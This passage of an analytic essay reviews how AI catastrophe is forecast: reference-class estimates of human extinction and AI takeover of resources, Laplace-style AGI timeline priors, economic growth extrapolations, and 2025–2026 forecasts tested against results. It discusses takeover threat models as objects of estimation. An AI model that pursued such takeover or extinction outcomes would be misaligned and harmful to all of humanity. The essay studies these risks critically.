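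In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff (2023) made the most thorough attempt to combine reference classes for AI. He collected six classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. He used them to estimate the probability that it would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. The table gives his weighted arithmetic means for the first fifty years after such an AI appears.

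| Reference class | Human extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in products | 2.3% | – |
| Weighted average | 3.8% | 16% |

The figures in the resources column don't all measure the same thing. The figure for earlier inventions, for example, is the probability that a major invention transforms the world.

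He gave the most weight to the class of capable species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. His averages for ten and fifty years imply a weight of about 53% for the species class, assuming he used the same weights for both. At that weight, it accounts for about 95% of the fifty-year average for extinction.

The reference class problem arises again within the class. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Across about 450 primate species, it is 0.11%. He included all three figures. He also gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, in which case even a human-like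 species would have practically no effect over fifty years.

The estimate from inventions is just as sensitive. Nobody has observed an invention that caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for events that have never happened. After *n* harmless cases, the rule gives the next one a probability of 1/(2*n* + 2) of causing extinction. Over ten years, his figure of 4.5% corresponds to about ten broad categories of threatening invention, and his figure of 0.5% to about 91 separate inventions. Estimates from the same history differ by a factor of eight, depending on how finely one divides it.

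The kind of average matters more than either of these choices. A geometric mean gives small numbers much more influence than an arithmetic mean does, and cuts the fifty-year probability of extinction from 3.8% to 0.03%. For the share of resources, Freitas-Groff reports a geometric mean of 26%. This looks like a mistake, because the species class has a geometric mean of 0.014% and would pull the average far below 26% if it had the largest weight.

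He called the exercise rough and meant it as a starting point, to be adjusted by argument. To the objection that he was playing reference class tennis, he replied that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. The last point is the best defence of his work. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely has to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals, and we can then ask them whether an AI would be similar in the relevant ways. His averages are much less useful, because they mostly reflect the weights he chose.

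*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is more skeptical. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, argues that even apparently unique events belong to usable classes. No country had ever left the euro, for instance, but a Greek exit could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. The article replies that human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than any such event, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes for real precedents. But poor precedents are still some evidence, and Freitas-Groff's results can at least show how little we can conclude from them.

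### Which error the class corrects

Armstrong suggested asking what a class is supposed to correct. In his comments on taw's post, he argued that classes affect forecasts in different ways. Learning that a field is politicised should make people less certain of its conclusions without changing their best guess much. The record of failed doom predictions should make them doubt the predicted suffering without changing their view of the underlying science, because earlier forecasters had underestimated how well people would adapt. He later made the same argument about planning, where past completion times correct the habit of overlooking delays. He saw the outside view as ordinary induction, with no special power.

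This is the most useful of the proposals because it replaces the vague question of which class is most similar with one that evidence could answer. It fails when nobody knows which error forecasters are making. Students' records show their optimism about deadlines, but in 2009 there was no comparable record of people predicting superhuman AI and being proved right or wrong.

### Many predictions and a single one

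Statistics can do much more when there are many outcomes. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two models that predict which patients will need readmission. Both models match the overall readmission rate in every group anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients, so the hospital seems to have to choose between them arbitrarily.

Roth and Tolbert show that it needn't. Suppose the models differ by more than five percentage points for at least 5% of patients. The hospital splits these patients by which model gives the higher number and takes the larger group, which contains at least 2.5% of all patients. In that group the models' average predictions differ by more than five points, so the actual readmission rate must be more than 2.5 points away from at least one of them. The hospital can then correct that model for this group. Every correction reduces the model's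 squared error, which can't go below zero, so the process has to end. In their example it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records to make the models agree to within five points for 95% of patients.

The disagreement defines the new reference class, so nobody has to think of the right one in advance. But the procedure needs known outcomes, and it doesn't establish any one patient's true probability. Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for individual predictions. The first superhuman AI is an individual case, and we don't have the outcomes of 34,000 others to check predictions against.

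In the discussion of *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, Hanson proposed treating the single case as one of many by collecting a history of past disputes, coding each for features such as politicisation, recording who now appears to have been right, and testing which rules of thumb the data support. Such a study could show whether contrarians, or people who reason about causes, deserve more trust than they get. It would be useful, but someone would still have to decide which of the coded features matter for AI.

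### Dropping the term

By 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, thought that the phrase "outside view" did more harm than good and that people should stop using it. He had heard it applied to reference class forecasting, but also to extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, correcting for one's own bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He said that he, too, had used it loosely.

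Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people trusted the other methods because of evidence that didn't apply to them. Studies of planning and forecasting tournaments support starting from a base rate, but not dismissing strange ideas or averaging a handful of analogies using intuitive weights. He had also met the argument that people have to rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AI take off. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He wanted people to name the method they were actually using, so that others could ask how well it works.

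One reply was that the old distinction is still worth having, because it names two kinds of reasoning that go wrong in different ways. Someone who extends a growth curve or counts failed prophecies is looking for patterns in what has happened, and doesn't need to know why it happened. Someone who works out how an AI might redesign itself is reasoning about a mechanism. That is true, but deference to experts doesn't fit on either side, since the experts may have used either kind of reasoning. The reply also doesn't address Kokotajlo's complaint about evidence. Even if extending a growth curve and counting late homework are the same kind of reasoning, the success of one doesn't show that the other is reliable.

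## Forecasts of transformative AI and how they have fared

Someone who can't find a convincing class of similar events can still estimate an event's probability from the number of times it has failed to happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how, using the example of the sunrise. Suppose a person knows only that the sun has risen on each of *n* days. Laplace assumed that it rises each day with the same unknown probability, and that every value of that probability was equally likely before the first day. The probability of another sunrise is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same reasoning, an event that has failed to happen *n* times in a row has a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial, which is never zero.

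Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

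Davidson thought this was far too high, because Laplace's starting assumption implies a 50% chance that the researchers of 1956 would succeed in their first year. He replaced the 50% with a probability *p* that the forecaster must choose. In his preferred version, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*), which is Laplace's rule when *p* is 1/2. If *p* is 1/300, the chance after 64 failures is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%, which matches the figure Davidson reports.

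He chose *p* using reference classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. From these he favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which give probabilities between 1% and 9%. He also tried counting trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit in before 2036. With his central assumptions, the probability rose to 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He set the weights behind it by intuition. Hanson and Hájek both reviewed the report.

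The choice of *p* matters much more than the record of failure. Sixty-four years without AGI only reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, which is a good reply to anyone who treats AGI's absence so far as strong evidence against it. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts AGI by 2036 well below 5% must think that, even in 1956, people should have expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years. But a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the framework, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial", let alone its probability. The objection has some merit, since nobody can observe *p*, and the reference classes only narrow it to a tenfold range.

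The method also ignores progress. AI improved faster in the six years to the end of 2026 than ever before, but the method counts those years only as six more failures. With ten years left and *p* at 1/300, the probability falls to 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence, and he has since revised his own view a great deal.

### A curve that reaches infinity

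David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, took the opposite approach, using almost nothing but economic history. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he took what he called a "radically outside view" and fitted a single equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Hanson had divided history into separate growth modes, but in Roodman's equation the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, in proportion to *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output. If *B* were zero, the growth rate would be constant. Roodman estimated it at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46 and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. As in Yudkowsky's sum for researchers running on their own chips, these ever-shorter periods add up to a finite time, after which output in the equation is infinite.

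Roodman added random shocks that could in principle have prevented the explosion, but the probability that it never comes was still only about 10^−69, and its median date was 2047. He pointed out that infinite output is physically impossible, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

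He contrasted this with an inside view on which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. That forecast also extends a past pattern, but a shorter one. Growth appears to accelerate over twelve thousand years of data but to hold steady over the last two hundred, so choosing a period is much like choosing a reference class.

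One forecast of this type has already reached its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to two thousand years of population figures. It matched the figures very well, and they calculated from it that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By then birth rates had been falling for decades and population was growing by roughly 1% a year.

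### Brains, aeroplanes and bombs

Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, used comparisons with the human brain and evolution in a 2020 draft report to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone could afford that much. In December 2021 Yudkowsky called forecasts based on such comparisons a trick that never works. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. In an earlier forecast of this kind, also listed in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the comparisons were useful as rough bounds, even if they couldn't pick out a year. Yudkowsky's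 objection is strong against a precise date but weaker against a bound, and he had no better way to get a date himself.

That September he had argued about the speed of the change with Cotra and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment. The transcript begins with the board game Go. Christiano calculated that AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, was about 3,200 rating points stronger than the best program of 2012. Programs usually gained about 200 points a year at the time, so AlphaZero had made 16 years' progress in about five. After some allowances, Christiano estimated that it was ten years ahead of schedule, having first guessed about six. He gave this little weight because few people had been working on Go, and he thought jumps become rarer as a technology becomes important and attracts money.

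Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect something more sudden than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that one could just as well cite the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and that he expected AGI to be different from all of these. Christiano accepted that as a position but asked for a prediction that would come true before the end of the world.

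Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on world output until it passed a critical threshold and no longer needed the human economy. He said that someone with 95% of the technology for building a self-replicating organism doesn't get 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had few uses for the same reason, and compared it to a self-driving car that could handle 99% of situations on the road.

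### Forecasts and results

Forecasts with numbers and dates provide better tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier tournaments) gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed the forecasts of the following years, including those Todd had given as a member of an expert panel.

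| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
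| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who heard a leader promise something in six months should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

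Superforecasters combine base rates, trends and arguments about causes, and the scores don't separate these methods, so the results aren't clear evidence against the outside view. Todd's account of his own errors is more informative. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old one, so he often forecast a pace halfway between. Forecasting either pace would have meant extending a past trend, and he would have done better to extend the more recent one. The rows of the table also aren't independent tests, because most of them reflect the same burst of progress.

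Most forecasters, Todd included, did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the critique of AI risk probabilities described earlier, would predict this too. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because firms, laws and habits adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated the case and stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. AI's results in mathematics don't refute them, because their claim is about how quickly technology spreads. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with their view. The absence of an economic jump also fits Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction, which he made for nearly the opposite reason, so it doesn't show which view is right.

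Bold public predictions have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 of them. Five had resolved by September 2026, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, which probably aren't typical.

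Public lists such as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions are a poor substitute for the dataset of long-range forecasts that Hanson had asked for in the comments on taw's post. The Archive goes back to 1958 but includes only forecasts that failed or are still open, so its success rate is zero by construction. It also counts a forecast as a failure if the predicted event happened late. In its first entry, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. taw's zeros were about whether the predicted events ever happened, so a list of missed dates can't support them.

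### A trend breaks

There was also a case in 2026 of the kind Yudkowsky had struggled to find in 2010, in which a steady trend broke just as its causes may have been changing. The trend was in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast, so extending the first line would have badly underestimated the later fall.

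The obvious explanation for the steep line is that AI was by then doing part of the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and extending it would be as big a mistake as extending the old one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it is the default explanation, which any other has to improve on. The curve covers 13 models, too few to show which explanation is right.

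METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, they suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress therefore have to choose which measure to extend.

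Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted people to stop using the term "outside view", has publicly extrapolated such trends for the last two years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) combined them with wargames and expert advice to write a scenario that ends with superhuman AI. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to 75%.

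Their forecasts have changed since then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported hardly any change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

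A single METR report on Anthropic was the main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the report's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate and got a median date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only those runs makes sense if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong, they may be no better than the rest. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

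METR's guess about the cause is also open to doubt. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, possibly because the same technique arrived there later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of four measures. On this reading, each company had one jump, and there is little reason to expect a series of them.

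Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects instead that the charts measure tidy test problems. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he compared the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time with the length implied by the extrapolations. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long for both. The gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. This is good evidence against treating test results as forecasts of ordinary work, but it doesn't explain away the revenue or the solved mathematics problems, which aren't test scores.

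### Hanson and Yudkowsky today

Hanson and Yudkowsky have both kept their positions. In a 2023 blog post, Hanson still thought the sudden takeoff of a single AI required a long list of unlikely assumptions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they declined to say when it would come.

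Nobody has yet seen the takeoff that either Hanson or Yudkowsky predicted. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and nothing suggests that it has begun to double in months. AI has also advanced without the software copies of human brains that Hanson expected to drive the change. No single AI has suddenly gone from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024 and Anthropic caught up, which looks more like the industry Christiano described. Yudkowsky could answer that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet, and nothing observed so far rules that out.

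If METR is right about Anthropic, his older argument that progress should speed up once AI does the research has more support than it had in 2008. Whether the speed-up reinforces itself is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and the third a bit stronger. The second is more doubtful, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed although its training computation grew no faster than before. This counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computing power, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several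 times today's pace. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did, but he writes that it "could still go either way" whether an intelligence explosion would follow.
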